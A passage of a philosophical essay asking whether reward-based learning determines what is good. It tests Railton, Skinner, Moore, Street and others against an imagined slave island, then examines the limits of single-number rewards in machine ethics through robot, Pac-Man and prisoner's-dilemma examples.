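It seems that moral judgments can be independent of authority and concerned with harm if some rewards come from how other people fare. Railton would add that the concern must be for the other person, not for relief from one's own discomfort. He cites an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, with real money and real electric shocks, in which adults on the whole paid more to spare a stranger a shock than to spare themselves. Relief from discomfort does not obviously explain that result, since getting a shock is surely more uncomfortable than knowing that a stranger will get one. But the volunteers may have been thinking of how they would feel about themselves afterwards, so a desire for approval could still partly explain it.

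Impartiality is the feature that a learned value is least likely to have. A learned value estimates reward to the learner, and the social drives that might supply that reward depend on who the other person is. People feel more for friends than for strangers, and according to Byrnes's theory, they even enjoy an enemy's suffering. Railton answers that brains build models from no particular point of view. A rat that has explored a maze forms a map of it, and while the rat rests, its brain can try out shortcuts it has never taken. A child might likewise form a map of her social world that includes everyone's pains and pleasures and in which she is one person among many.

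An accurate mental map of what other people feel and want doesn't determine how someone will treat them. A con man, for example, needs one to rob his victims. Railton can reply that most people, unlike the con man, also respond with sympathy to what they imagine. But if they sympathise more with their friends, their mental map will favour their friends too.

One of Railton's polls suggests how people might correct for this. He asked whether a self-driving car should swerve to save five pedestrians if this would kill its passenger, and only 38% of his students said yes. At the next class he asked whether they had imagined themselves inside the car or outside it, and 66% said inside. When he repeated the original question after they had seen that result, 57% said the car should swerve, and a week later 63% did. Some students may have followed the majority. Others apparently realised that their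 answer depended on where they had pictured themselves, and thought it shouldn't.

No one had rewarded the second group for changing their minds, and the number of deaths was the same as before. A defender of step (4) could say that these students had learned over many years that people admire fairness, and so had come to find it unpleasant to notice a bias in themselves. This is possible, and it would explain why they cared about the bias, but not how they recognised it as one. To recognise it, they had to compare their answer from inside the car with the one they would have given from the crossing, and ask whether anything but their own position justified the difference.

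## Whether what is reinforced is thereby good

The students who changed their minds about the self-driving car assumed that one answer could be better than another, regardless of which they had learned. Step (5), which people often attach to the feedback account, is the claim that the process that teaches people their values also determines what is good. If that is true, the students' assumption is harder to defend.

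Slavery is a hard case for the claim that learning determines what is good. Imagine an island of 1,000 people, 900 free and 100 enslaved. The slaves rake salt in the sun, and the free islanders live on what the salt sells for. Every child on the island, free or slave, gets smiles for speaking well of slavery and a slap for questioning it. As adults, all of them, including the slaves, think slavery is right, feel pleased when they uphold it and would be ashamed to oppose it. The claim therefore implies that slavery on this island is good.

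### Good as reinforcing

Skinner defined good and bad in terms of reinforcement. "Good things are positive reinforcers," he wrote in a chapter on values in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), and the things people call bad are negative reinforcers. By this definition, calling a thing good classifies it by its effect on behavior. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Skinner's Quote of the Day* (2021) reprints several lines from the chapter.

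For Skinner, goodness is relative to a person, because a thing is good for those whom it reinforces. As Rottschaefer (1982) explains in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, a positive reinforcer is anything that makes an act more likely by following it. Skinner thought that pleasure can be a clue to what reinforces people, but that it does not make anything good. On his view, nutritious food is good because it keeps the body working, whatever it tastes like.

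The islanders chase runaways and teach their children to do the same, and each success makes them more likely to do it again. Keeping slavery going reinforces them, so by Skinner's definition it is good for them. A visitor who calls it bad would mean only that it does not reinforce her. The islanders could agree with her and carry on, as a man who likes olives can agree that his wife dislikes them. But the visitor thinks the islanders are wrong about whether slavery is bad, and under Skinner's definition there is no fact, beyond whom it reinforces, for them to be wrong about.

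The philosopher Max Hocutt defends a version that treats moral goodness separately. He holds that an act is morally good if it reinforces other people for reinforcing it. Neighbours who praise a man for paying his debts benefit when he pays, so they go on praising people who pay. This explains how paying a debt can be morally good even though the man gets no pleasure from it. On the island, however, this definition would make returning a runaway slave morally good.

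Skinner's critics raised a similar problem about a sadist who finds other people's pain reinforcing. Rottschaefer answers that Skinner was concerned with what reinforces human beings as a species, not with what reinforces one person or one society. Food and sex reinforce people because they helped the species survive. So if slavery is bad for human survival, the islanders' training does not make it good.

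This reply changes the definition. Cigarettes strongly reinforce smoking and kill many smokers. If survival is the standard, smoking is bad no matter how reinforcing it is. Slavery, however, might not be bad by that standard, since the island could last for a thousand years. Rottschaefer points out that by survival Skinner meant more than staying alive. Skinner's goals for a culture included medical care, a healthy environment and a willingness to examine its own practices, which the islanders lack. But a slave owner could ask why the list includes self-examination and not obedience, which has also helped societies last, and appealing to reinforcement would not answer that question.

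### The open question argument

G. E. Moore attacked all definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Applied to Skinner's definition, his open question argument runs as follows.

1. If "good" means "reinforcing", then to ask whether a reinforcing thing is good is to ask whether a reinforcing thing is reinforcing.
2. Nobody who understands the word can wonder whether a reinforcing thing is reinforcing.
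3. People who understand both words can wonder whether a reinforcing thing is good.
4. So "good" does not mean "reinforcing".
5. The same is true of "pleasant", "desired", "useful for survival" and every other term for a natural property.
6. So goodness is not a natural property.

The island example makes (3) easy to accept, because an islander who learned exactly how her parents had trained her could still wonder whether slavery was good.

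The standard reply is that (6) does not follow, because two terms can name one property without meaning the same. A child can use the word "water" correctly for years before she hears of hydrogen or oxygen. If she then asks whether water is H₂O, her question makes sense, and the answer is yes. Hocutt likewise thinks that Moore's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "meaning". It would succeed against a definition meant to give the connotation of "good", the idea the word conveys, but a naturalist can say what goodness is without giving the word's connotation. Even the step to (4) is doubtful, since a correct definition need not be obvious. Many people who can recognise a circle have never thought of it as the set of points at the same distance from a centre.

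The argument therefore does not refute Skinner, but the reply shows only that goodness could be the same property as being reinforcing. Chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, because they could split it into hydrogen and oxygen and make it again by burning the hydrogen. The island is evidence against Skinner's identification, because slavery there is reinforcing and seems plainly bad. This objection depends on our conviction that slavery is bad, which is also learned, rather than on what the words mean.

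### What Lonnie needed

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) proposes a form of naturalism in which reinforcement helps people discover what is good but does not make it good. He sets two requirements for facts about value, which he calls independence and feedback. The facts must hold whether or not anyone believes them, and they must be able to influence people's thoughts and actions, as the strength of a bridge affects people who drive over it.

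Railton starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller abroad, feels miserable and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, and milk, which is hard to digest, will make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and who makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. If Lonnie-Plus were about to find himself in Lonnie's place, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton considers this wish, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because their situations are so different.

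In general, something is good for a person if it satisfies an objective interest of this kind. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. The same facts explain the recommendation. They also explain why Tad, another traveller in the same condition who wants clear fluids and drinks them, perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Lonnie might be quite sure that he needs milk, but that would not help him.

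Experience can bring Lonnie's wants closer to his interests. He drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and drinks two bottles. A few hours later his mood is improving, so he takes more to his hotel, finds the taste consoling, and wakes up the next morning feeling far better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or something like it. After several trips he wants clear drinks when he feels this way and dislikes the thought of milk, though he may never find out that he was dehydrated.

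This is ordinary reinforcement, and Railton expects it to be common, because people whose wants never came to fit their basic needs would not have survived long. He also expects it to fail often, since someone may never have the experiences that would correct a want, and people can learn from their culture to want things that are bad for them. Skinner counts whatever reinforces Lonnie as good for him, whereas Railton treats a reinforced want as fallible evidence of what is good for him.

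Tam, a slave on the island, wants above all to please his owner. Tam-Plus knows what the salt is doing to Tam's eyes, what the owner earns from his work and what Tam's life would be like if he were free. Tam-Plus would probably want Tam to want freedom. But suppose years of praise have made Tam love obedience for its own sake, so deeply that no information would change it. On Railton's theory, serving his owner may then be good for Tam, and the owners have changed his interests as well as his wants. Railton cannot rule this out. He admits that some people may have interests in things others find repulsive, and he would rather call such things morally bad than insist they could never be good for anyone.

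### A society that thinks itself just

Owning slaves may be in an owner's interest, so Railton needs a further account of moral rightness. He defines it as what would be rational, given full information, from a social point of view that counts the interests of everyone affected equally. An arrangement is more or less right depending on how closely it approaches this standard.

Railton argues that what ought to be the case can help explain what happens. His example is a roof that collapsed under snow because the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights and were only two-by-sixes. The "ought" helps explain the collapse because rafters that fall short of the standard tend to break. Societies that fall short of his moral standard likewise tend to have trouble with the people whose interests they neglect.

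In one of Railton's examples, which is very close to the island, everyone in a society believes it to be just, but its arrangements neglect the interests of some group. Railton expects alienation, low morale and weakening authority to appear before anyone's beliefs about justice change, and to help explain why they change. On the island, slaves who sincerely approve of slavery might still work slowly, fall ill and quarrel. If they begin to connect these troubles with the work, they may press for shorter hours, and any concession would take their interests slightly more into account.

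Railton cites rebellions against the feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. He adds that rules against violence, theft and promise-breaking gained wide acceptance more easily than rules against slavery or caste. Almost anyone can rob a neighbour, so almost everyone gains from a rule against robbery, whereas slaves can do little to their owners. He does not claim that history moves steadily toward justice. Plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He calls his historical account sketchy and one-sided, and it better supports the claim that such pressures exist than the claim that they usually prevail.

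Unrest also depends on power. A hundred slaves among nine hundred free people might never manage a revolt, and the owners would cause a lot of unrest if someone freed them. Railton accepts that isolation, upbringing or repression can keep neglected interests from having any effect. But if the amount of unrest reflects power as well as need, it cannot establish that a slave's interests matter as much as an owner's, a claim that comes instead from Railton's definition of rightness.

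Counting everyone's interests equally might still not show that the island's slavery is wrong. Railton's theory adds up people's interests and ranks the arrangement with the highest total as best. Suppose slavery costs each of the 100 slaves 20 units of well-being and gives each of the 900 free islanders 3. The slaves lose 2,000 units and the others gain 2,700, so slavery raises the total by 700. If each slave loses 30 units instead, slavery lowers the total by 300. Slavery very likely does more harm than either calculation assumes, but many people would think it wrong even if the first were accurate. A naturalist could change the standard to give more weight to those who are worst off. Railton mentions versions that take distribution into account, but admits that the historical patterns he describes are too general to decide between close rivals.

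Richard Boyd identifies goodness with a cluster of goods rather than a single total. These goods meet important human needs and include friendship, cooperation, health and some control over one's own life. In moderation, they tend to support one another. For instance, someone with good friends copes better with illness, and people who control their own work often cooperate more willingly. Education, mutual respect and democratic government help hold the cluster together. Boyd counts acts and institutions as good to the extent that they promote these goods or whatever sustains them.

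Slavery damages this cluster by taking away slaves' control over their lives, giving owners a reason to keep them ignorant and making friendship between slave and free difficult. But bad things can also support one another. On the island, fear discourages questions, which keeps people ignorant and therefore easier to frighten. So a cluster is not good merely because it sustains itself. Boyd's cluster has a better claim to be good because it meets human needs, but the view that everyone's needs matter still requires a defence.

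Railton grants that someone can always ask Moore's question, whether a thing that meets his definitions is really good. He calls the definitions reforming, meaning that they may revise what people ordinarily have in mind. He thinks the question will trouble us less if the definitions capture most of what we want from the word "good" and help explain what people do.

### The best policy for which reward?

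Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, try to derive an objective ethics from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They treat a person as a learner in a Markov decision process, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the learner's act. A policy assigns an act to each situation, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward. They identify acting ethically with following the optimal policy.

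Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho rely on three theorems. The first is that an optimal policy always exists if there are finitely many situations and acts and the rewards are bounded. The second is that Q-learning, a form of habit learning, eventually arrives at the correct values under certain conditions. The third, the policy gradient theorem, gives a formula for how expected reward changes as a learner adjusts its policy. They conclude that an objective ethics exists and that people can follow it and learn it from experience.

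Suppose a runaway slave asks a free islander for shelter, and the islander's decision will end the matter. The table gives made-up rewards for her choice under three reward functions.

| What she is rewarded for | Hide him | Return him | Optimal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her neighbours' approval | −4 | +4 | Return him |
| The island's salt production | −1 | +1 | Return him |
| The runaway's welfare | +10 | −10 | Hide him |

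The theorems apply equally to every row, and would also apply to a reward function that gave points for stealing. They guarantee that each function has a best policy, but they do not show that one function is better than another.

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho recognise that everything depends on the reward function and call it the main point that needs reflection. They observe that rewarding only the individual's own good leads to egoism and that rewarding the good of all humanity leads to utilitarianism. They also explain moral disagreement between cultures by differences in reward functions. But then the islanders and their critics have different optimal policies, and nothing in the mathematics shows that the islanders should change theirs. Ashby set this problem aside when he assumed that outside considerations had already determined a regulator's goal.

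Their main candidate for a shared reward is survival. They argue that there is an objective policy that gives humanity its best chance of surviving. There may well be, but it would only be the best means to survival. If enslaving a tenth of humanity raised humanity's chance of survival from 98% to 99%, the policy would require it. Anyone who rejects this result thinks other things matter besides survival, and needs a reason to include them, which the theorems do not provide.

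The theorems about learning also help less than they seem to. Q-learning is certain to reach the right values only if the learner tries every act in every situation infinitely often, which on the island would include every possible cruelty. The policy gradient formula identifies small changes that would increase reward, but a learner who follows it can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. Islanders who only adjusted the rules of slavery might likewise never try abolition.

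### Learned values and moral truth

Drives and training helped cause both the islanders' approval of slavery and our condemnation of it. The American philosopher Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that such causes are a problem for moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and Street asks realists whether that influence had anything to do with moral truth.

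If the selection that shaped our values had nothing to do with moral truth, those values could be true only by luck, and we would have no reason to trust them. Realists might answer that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and that a rival hypothesis explains our values better. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who neglected them. This would have happened whether or not caring for children is good, so moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

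The same argument applies to learning within a lifetime. The island's owners praise children for approving of slavery because that approval suits the owners, and they would praise the children just as warmly whether slavery was good or bad.

Railton's theory has an answer to the charge of luck. Lonnie felt better after the 7-Up because he needed fluids. Natural selection favoured creatures who feel better when they get what they need, so it is no coincidence that such feelings are a guide to their interests. Street thinks naturalists only move the problem, because they must use their existing values to decide which natural facts count as good before they can say that feelings track what is good. Railton chose to count everyone's interests equally, but a philosopher on the island might have found it just as natural to count an owner's interests twice.

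Railton offers a way to criticise some learned values without rejecting all of them. He thinks we should doubt a moral intuition, however firmly we hold it, if pressures toward counting everyone's interests play no important role in the best explanation of it. The islanders' approval fails this test, because the children got the same praise whatever happened to the slaves. Opposition to slavery does better where it grew out of slaves' resistance and their accounts of their lives. The test explains why we may trust one learned conviction more than another, but it will persuade only people who already agree that everyone's interests count.

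### Bad data and bad training

Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, agreed with Railton in *The Rat-a-gorical Imperative* (2017) that reward can produce subtle intuitions, but argued that they are only as good as the data and training behind them.

A moral feeling trained on ordinary cases may mislead in an unusual one. An aversion to pushing people is a good guide in a playground, but on the footbridge a push would save more lives than it takes. Greene thinks the aversion is then a correct response to the usual situation rather than to the one at hand. The training may also reward the wrong thing. In his view, moral feelings are fairly reliable about cooperation within a group but much less reliable about conflicts between groups, because each group trains its members in its own values. The islanders are an extreme case of bad training, since long practice has made them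 more confident but has not corrected their error.

Railton can defend learned feelings by citing his polls, in which students judged pushing differently on the footbridge and outside the bus. Their feelings therefore seem able to adjust to unfamiliar cases. This is a reasonable answer to Greene about the footbridge, though it does not prove that those feelings were right.

It helps less with the island. If the feedback is biased, a more flexible learner may learn the bias more thoroughly. An islander who sees a slave flinch might feel sympathy that her training never intended, and begin to doubt what she has learned. But she can also look away, as we would expect from Byrnes's account of sympathy. Railton himself thought in 1986 that the dominant moral views are unlikely to serve everyone's interests where interests conflict sharply and power is very unequal, so his view is close to Greene's,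 at least on slavery.

Greene recommends that people facing unfamiliar problems reason slowly about consequences instead of relying on feeling. That would expose some errors, such as a false belief that the slaves are healthy. But a person who reasons about consequences still has to decide how much each one matters. An islander who gives the slaves' suffering no weight could reason without a mistake and still keep her slaves.

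### Deciding what to do

Suppose the runaway asks Mara, a free islander, to hide him. She feels strongly that she should send him back. A psychologist explains that she feels this because her parents and teachers praised her for approving of slavery. This may fully explain her feeling, but she still has to decide what to do.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes this objection in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that a theory explaining why people have moral feelings may satisfy an observer without giving those people a reason to act on their feelings. She imagines that evolution has given people a powerful instinct to do whatever preserves the species. Someone about to sacrifice his life because of that instinct could fully believe the theory and still ask whether he should do it.

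The objection applies to admirable feelings as well. If Mara pities the runaway, learning that pity comes from an unlearned drive does not by itself give her a reason to hide him. Learning that hiding him meets Railton's standard of rightness would not give her one either, and Railton accepts this. Drawing on Hume, he imagines a knave who admits that his attitude is unjust and adds, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks the knave is right to call his attitude unjust, but may have no reason to change it, because reasons depend on a person's ends. He compares morality with logic. Two trivial beliefs can contradict each other even if the person who holds them has no good reason to spend a week finding them. Railton thinks we should respond to people like the knave by changing the way we live, so that acting morally more often serves the ends people actually have.

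Korsgaard wants a reason that applies to the knave as well. She argues that a person who can step back from her desires needs principles she can endorse on reflection, and that endorsing any principle commits her to valuing humanity, in herself and in everyone else. If this is right, Mara has a reason to hide the runaway whatever she wants. But it seems an owner could value his own power to choose without valuing that of his slaves, and critics have often doubted the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's.

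People who hold that values depend on our attitudes answer Korsgaard differently, by denying that Mara needs a reason from outside everything she cares about. On Lewis's (1989) theory, for example, a thing is valuable if we would be disposed to favour it under suitable conditions, such as imagining it as fully as we can. Mara's upbringing explains where her attitudes came from, but it doesn't have to justify them. She can examine them by imagining a day in the salt pools, or by asking whether her approval of slavery fits with her belief that nobody should hit a child. If her approval would not survive this, slavery is not good by her own standards, even though she was trained to approve of it. So a theory that bases values on attitudes does not have to accept step (5).

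Street also holds that values depend on attitudes, which is how she escapes the dilemma she poses for realists. If moral truths depend on what people care about, it takes no luck for our evolved values to match them. But suppose Mara's neighbour Corin imagines the salt pools vividly, finds no conflict among his values and approves of slavery as much as ever. On Street's view, he has no reason to free anyone. She accepts the same conclusion about an imaginary Caligula who is perfectly consistent and wants above all to torture people. We may doubt that anyone so consistent has ever lived, and our own values give us good reason to stop Corin. But if Street is right, we would be wrong to tell him that he has overlooked a reason to free people.

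## Machines trained on moral rewards or simulated needs

Mara did not choose what rewards her, but an engineer who builds a learning machine chooses what rewards it, and has to state that choice precisely enough for a program to compute it. Usually the engineer writes a reward function that gives the machine one number at each step, and the machine learns to maximise the total. This practice relies on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such a number. If the hypothesis fails for some moral goals, no amount of training on a single reward will teach a machine exactly those goals.

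### Two patients and a robot

Suppose a hospital robot can make one visit in the morning and one in the evening, each to either Alma or Ben. Its designers want both patients visited, in either order. They use an *additive reward*, in which each act in each situation earns a fixed number and the robot's total is the sum of these numbers. Here m stands for the rewards in the morning and e for those in the evening.

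| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | Ben | Yes | m(Alma) + e(Ben) |
| Ben | Alma | Yes | m(Ben) + e(Alma) |
| Alma | Alma | No | m(Alma) + e(Alma) |
| Ben | Ben | No | m(Ben) + e(Ben) |

The two acceptable plans have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains all four rewards once. So if both acceptable plans earn 10, the unacceptable plans earn 20 between them, and at least one earns 10 or more. No choice of the four rewards can make both acceptable plans earn more than both unacceptable ones. This still holds if the robot discounts the evening rewards, because both shrink by the same factor.

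In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an example with this structure to prove that no reward on situations and acts can pick out certain sets of acceptable behavior. In another example, a robot on a grid may go north, south, east or west but must never turn. No such reward can make all four straight routes better than every route with a turn.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states exactly when some reward can make a given set of plans the best ones. Each situation must have its own list of right acts, and every combination of choices from these lists must be acceptable. The designer can then give 0 for any act on that situation's list and −1 for any other. The hospital rule fails this test because visiting Alma and visiting Ben must both be on the morning and evening lists, which would also make two visits to Alma acceptable.

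The same condition rules out some uses of chance. If the robot has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, Alma and Ben, many people would want it to toss a coin. But if the coin toss earns the highest possible reward, giving the dose to Alma must earn just as much, and so must giving it to Ben. A robot that always favoured Alma would therefore earn the same reward as one that tossed a coin.

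These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues simulated small worlds with a handful of situations and acts, drew 200 random sets of acceptable plans for each kind of world, and had an algorithm look for a reward that would single out each set. In nearly every kind of world, the algorithm failed for some of the sets, and it failed more often when the acceptable plans differed more from one another.

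Designers can set a weaker requirement, that every acceptable plan earn more than every unacceptable one. This helps with some rules, though not with the hospital rule. Suppose the only rule is that Alma must get at least one visit. With a reward of 1 for each visit to her, all three acceptable plans earn more than the unacceptable one. But visiting Alma twice earns the most, so a robot that maximises its reward will never visit Ben, even though its designers had no objection to his getting a visit.

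Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the robot will work may therefore be unable to write the right reward.

None of this does much to weaken the claim that people learn their moral evaluations from reward. The proof assumes that the robot treats every evening as the same situation. But a nurse remembers in the evening whom she visited in the morning, and her rewards can depend on that memory.

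### Profit and injuries

Additive reward also has trouble with strict priorities. Suppose a delivery company wants its robots never to accept an extra injury for the sake of profit, however large. It sets the reward at the profit in euros minus w for each injury. A profit of more than w euros then outweighs an injury, so no w is large enough if there is no limit to the profit a robot can make.

If a robot can never earn more than €100, a w of 101 makes an immediate injury outweigh anything it could earn. Discounting can supply such a limit, since €1 a step with γ = 0.99 adds up to at most €100 however long the robot works. But the robot would still make two trades that strict priority forbids. It would earn €1 now by causing an injury 460 steps later, because discounting shrinks the penalty to 101 × 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 0.99. It would also accept a 1 in 200 risk of an immediate injury for €1,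 because the expected penalty is only about 0.5.

The company could instead make each additional euro count for less, so that the robot's profits never add up to as much as one injury. The reward for a euro would then depend on how many the robot had already earned, so it would no longer be a fixed number for each act in each situation.

### Several rewards, limits and memory

One response to these problems is to give the machine several separate rewards. The hospital robot could record visits to Alma and visits to Ben as separate totals and count a plan as acceptable only if both totals reach 1. A plan with two visits to Alma and none to Ben would then fail. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves more generally that, apart from degenerate cases, for any set of acceptable plans that don't choose actions at random, there is a set of several rewards that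 characterises it. The designers still have to decide how the totals should affect what the robot does, and much of the disagreement about fairness is over that decision.

A second option is a hard constraint. The delivery company can program its robot to maximize profit while keeping expected injuries within some limit. No amount of profit then justifies exceeding the limit. Within it, though, the robot's objective gives no credit for fewer injuries, so with a limit of one a year, the robot would go from none to one for a small gain in profit. And if every available plan exceeds the limit, the constraint gives no guidance. This is a problem in the dilemmas philosophers often discuss, where somebody dies whatever the agent does.

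The third is to let reward depend on history. The designers of the hospital robot could split the evening into two situations, "evening after visiting Alma" and "evening after visiting Ben", and reward the robot for going to the other patient. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing new situations can resolve a counterexample from Abel and colleagues in a similar way. Abel and colleagues left such rewards out partly because they are hard to learn. With two possible visits a day, there are more than a billion histories after thirty days. The robot does not need to distinguish all of them to share its visits fairly, but someone must first make a moral decision about which parts of the past matter.

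### What a number leaves out

A woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way she sees a child drowning and stops to save the child. She does the right thing but still owes her friend an apology. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use this familiar example to separate the overall verdict on an act from the considerations that contribute to it. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, even though the child's life outweighs it.

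Knoks and Slavkovik ask which moral words fit which parts of a reinforcement learner. Given a reward function that stands for morality, an act is right if it is part of the plan that earns the most reward. Rewards come in degrees, unlike right and wrong, so they look more like reasons, or like goodness in some respect. But a single reward function allows for only one kind of reason. It could assign 0 both to tying a shoelace and to an operation that saves a man's sight but leaves him without a hand. A robot that stores only the total cannot report what it gave up, so it has no basis for an apology.

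Adding moral reasons together is also a problem, because they come in different kinds and it is not obvious that a promise and a life belong on the same scale. If each is given a number, the numbers can be added even if it makes no sense to add a promise to a life.

On this analysis, a designer first needs a reward function for morality that is separate from the one for the machine's task. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a well-known experiment with Pac-Man for lacking one. In the ordinary game, Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot, 500 for clearing the board and 200 for eating a scared ghost. Noothigattu and colleagues added the rule that it should not eat ghosts. Their program inferred a second set of rewards, with a weight of −0.97 for eating a ghost, from demonstrations by players who obeyed this rule. It then trained a second policy on those rewards. Another algorithm chose between the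 two policies at each moment. Depending on how the researchers set this algorithm, Pac-Man either left the ghosts alone or scored more points. But the second set of rewards also gave credit for doing well in the game, so no part of the system represents morality separately from success in the game.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come closer to what Knoks and Slavkovik want. Their agents have a separate reward for each of several values and rank the values in a strict order. The agent satisfies the first value as well as it can, then the second as well as it can without loss to the first, and so on. With several rewards, there can be several moral reasons for an act. But the order never changes. If other people's welfare ranks above keeping promises, the agent saves the drowning child, but it would also break a solemn promise to a dying friend to spare a stranger the slightest inconvenience.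 Most philosophers think the relative importance of two reasons can differ from case to case.

A learner could instead work with explicit reasons. Suppose a household robot gives "I promised" a weight of 4, "someone will be slightly inconvenienced" a weight of 1 and "someone may die" a weight of 1,000. It adds up the reasons for and against each act, and can report afterwards which ones it overrode. Feedback would change the weights. If people object when the robot breaks a promise to save somebody a short walk, it can give all promises more weight, which also changes its behavior in cases nobody has complained about. Knoks, Alcaraz and Streit have worked on a hybrid system that uses a search procedure to estimate such weights.

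This design makes the machine's verdicts easier to explain, which Knoks and Slavkovik count in its favour, but it does not explain why a promise is a reason at all. They say that requires a moral theory, and followers of Bentham and of Kant could use the same list and justify it differently. A robot that only adjusts weights will also never discover a reason missing from its list. If each weight is fixed, the robot will treat a promise made at gunpoint like any other, unless the list also includes threats.

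### Fair offers and moral rewards

Some designers build a moral value into the reward and watch what the machine learns. A simple setting for this is a gridworld, a simulated grid where a program moves around and collects rewards. In one proposed gridworld, modeled on the ultimatum game, an agent would learn to trade off profit against fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse very low offers, even though they lose money by refusing.

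Suppose the agent is the second player, the pot is €10, and its reward for accepting is the money it gets minus half the difference between the two players' shares. An offer of €4 is worth 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, so it accepts. An offer of €2 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so it refuses, which gives it a reward of 0. A designer could adjust the weight on inequality until the agent refused about as often as people do. This would require no theory of how fairness works, so a good match would not show that the agent refuses low offers for the same reasons people do.

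In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave agents rewards based on moral theories and had them play games in pairs. The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player therefore gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other player does.

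The selfish agent's reward was its own payoff, and the utilitarian agent's was the sum of both players' payoffs. To calculate the equality agent's reward, the difference between the two payoffs was divided by their sum, and the result was subtracted from 1. The kindness agent got 5 whenever it cooperated. A mixed agent's reward was half equality and half kindness, with kindness scaled down to a maximum of 1.

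| Agent | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A sixth agent, which the researchers called deontological, lost 5 if it defected against a player who had cooperated in the round before, and otherwise got 0. The agents learned by Q-learning, a form of habit learning, and their only input was what both players had done in the previous round. The researchers ran every pairing 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. The agents chose at random at first and gradually shifted to the move with the highest learned value.

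By the end, the selfish agent always defected. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated, so they did well with one another, but the selfish agent exploited them in every run. Most of this follows from the rewards in the table. The utilitarian agent gets 1 more for cooperating than for defecting, whatever the other player does, and the kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating even if the other player gains nothing from it. The mixed agent gets more for cooperating with a defector (0.7) than for defecting too (0.5), so giving equality and kindness equal weight did not protect it from exploitation.

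The deontological agent's steady cooperation is harder to explain. Against a player who always defects, it gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so its reward favors neither choice. It may have kept cooperating only because of how the program broke ties. If so, its cooperation with the selfish agent is not evidence about the norm that Tennant and colleagues were trying to model.

The equality agent, which gets as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, always ended up in mutual defection with the selfish agent, and did so with another equality agent in half of the runs. It also exploited the four cooperative agents in 15% to 20% of runs, which reduced its own reward. Tennant and colleagues found that it did this because it had not finished learning, and that in longer games it slowly came to cooperate. So rewarding equality produced less equality than rewarding kindness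 did, at least over 10,000 rounds.

The selfish agent also sometimes failed to learn which action gave it the higher reward. In the stag hunt, another of the games, cooperating with a cooperator gives a reward of 5 and defecting gives 4, yet the selfish agent defected against cooperative agents in up to 43% of runs. An agent's behavior can therefore be a poor guide to its reward function.

Tennant and colleagues later used moral rewards to train a language model on similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that they used both utilitarian and deontological rewards, and that the model applied what it had learned to other games of the same kind. *MoralReason* points out that the other games resembled the training games and that the training was long, so the result is weak evidence that the model had learned a general moral outlook. The training also rewarded only the model's final choice,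 so a model that cooperated because cooperation was fair would get the same reward as one that cooperated because it had misread the payoffs. *MoralReason* proposes training the model's reasoning as well.

### Feeding a partner

Engineers wrote the moral rewards into all of these agents. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) instead gave their agents a drive similar to hunger. Each agent has an energy level and, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, gets reward when that level moves closer to a set point. Yoshida and Man studied what else such an agent needs before it will feed another.

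The simplest simulation copies a study in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 0.1 probability of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. If either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, the simulation ends and restarts.

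Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy. The third could not, but the researchers *coupled* the two agents' needs by adding half of the partner's distance from its set point to the possessor's own distance. The fourth could see its partner's energy and also had the coupling.

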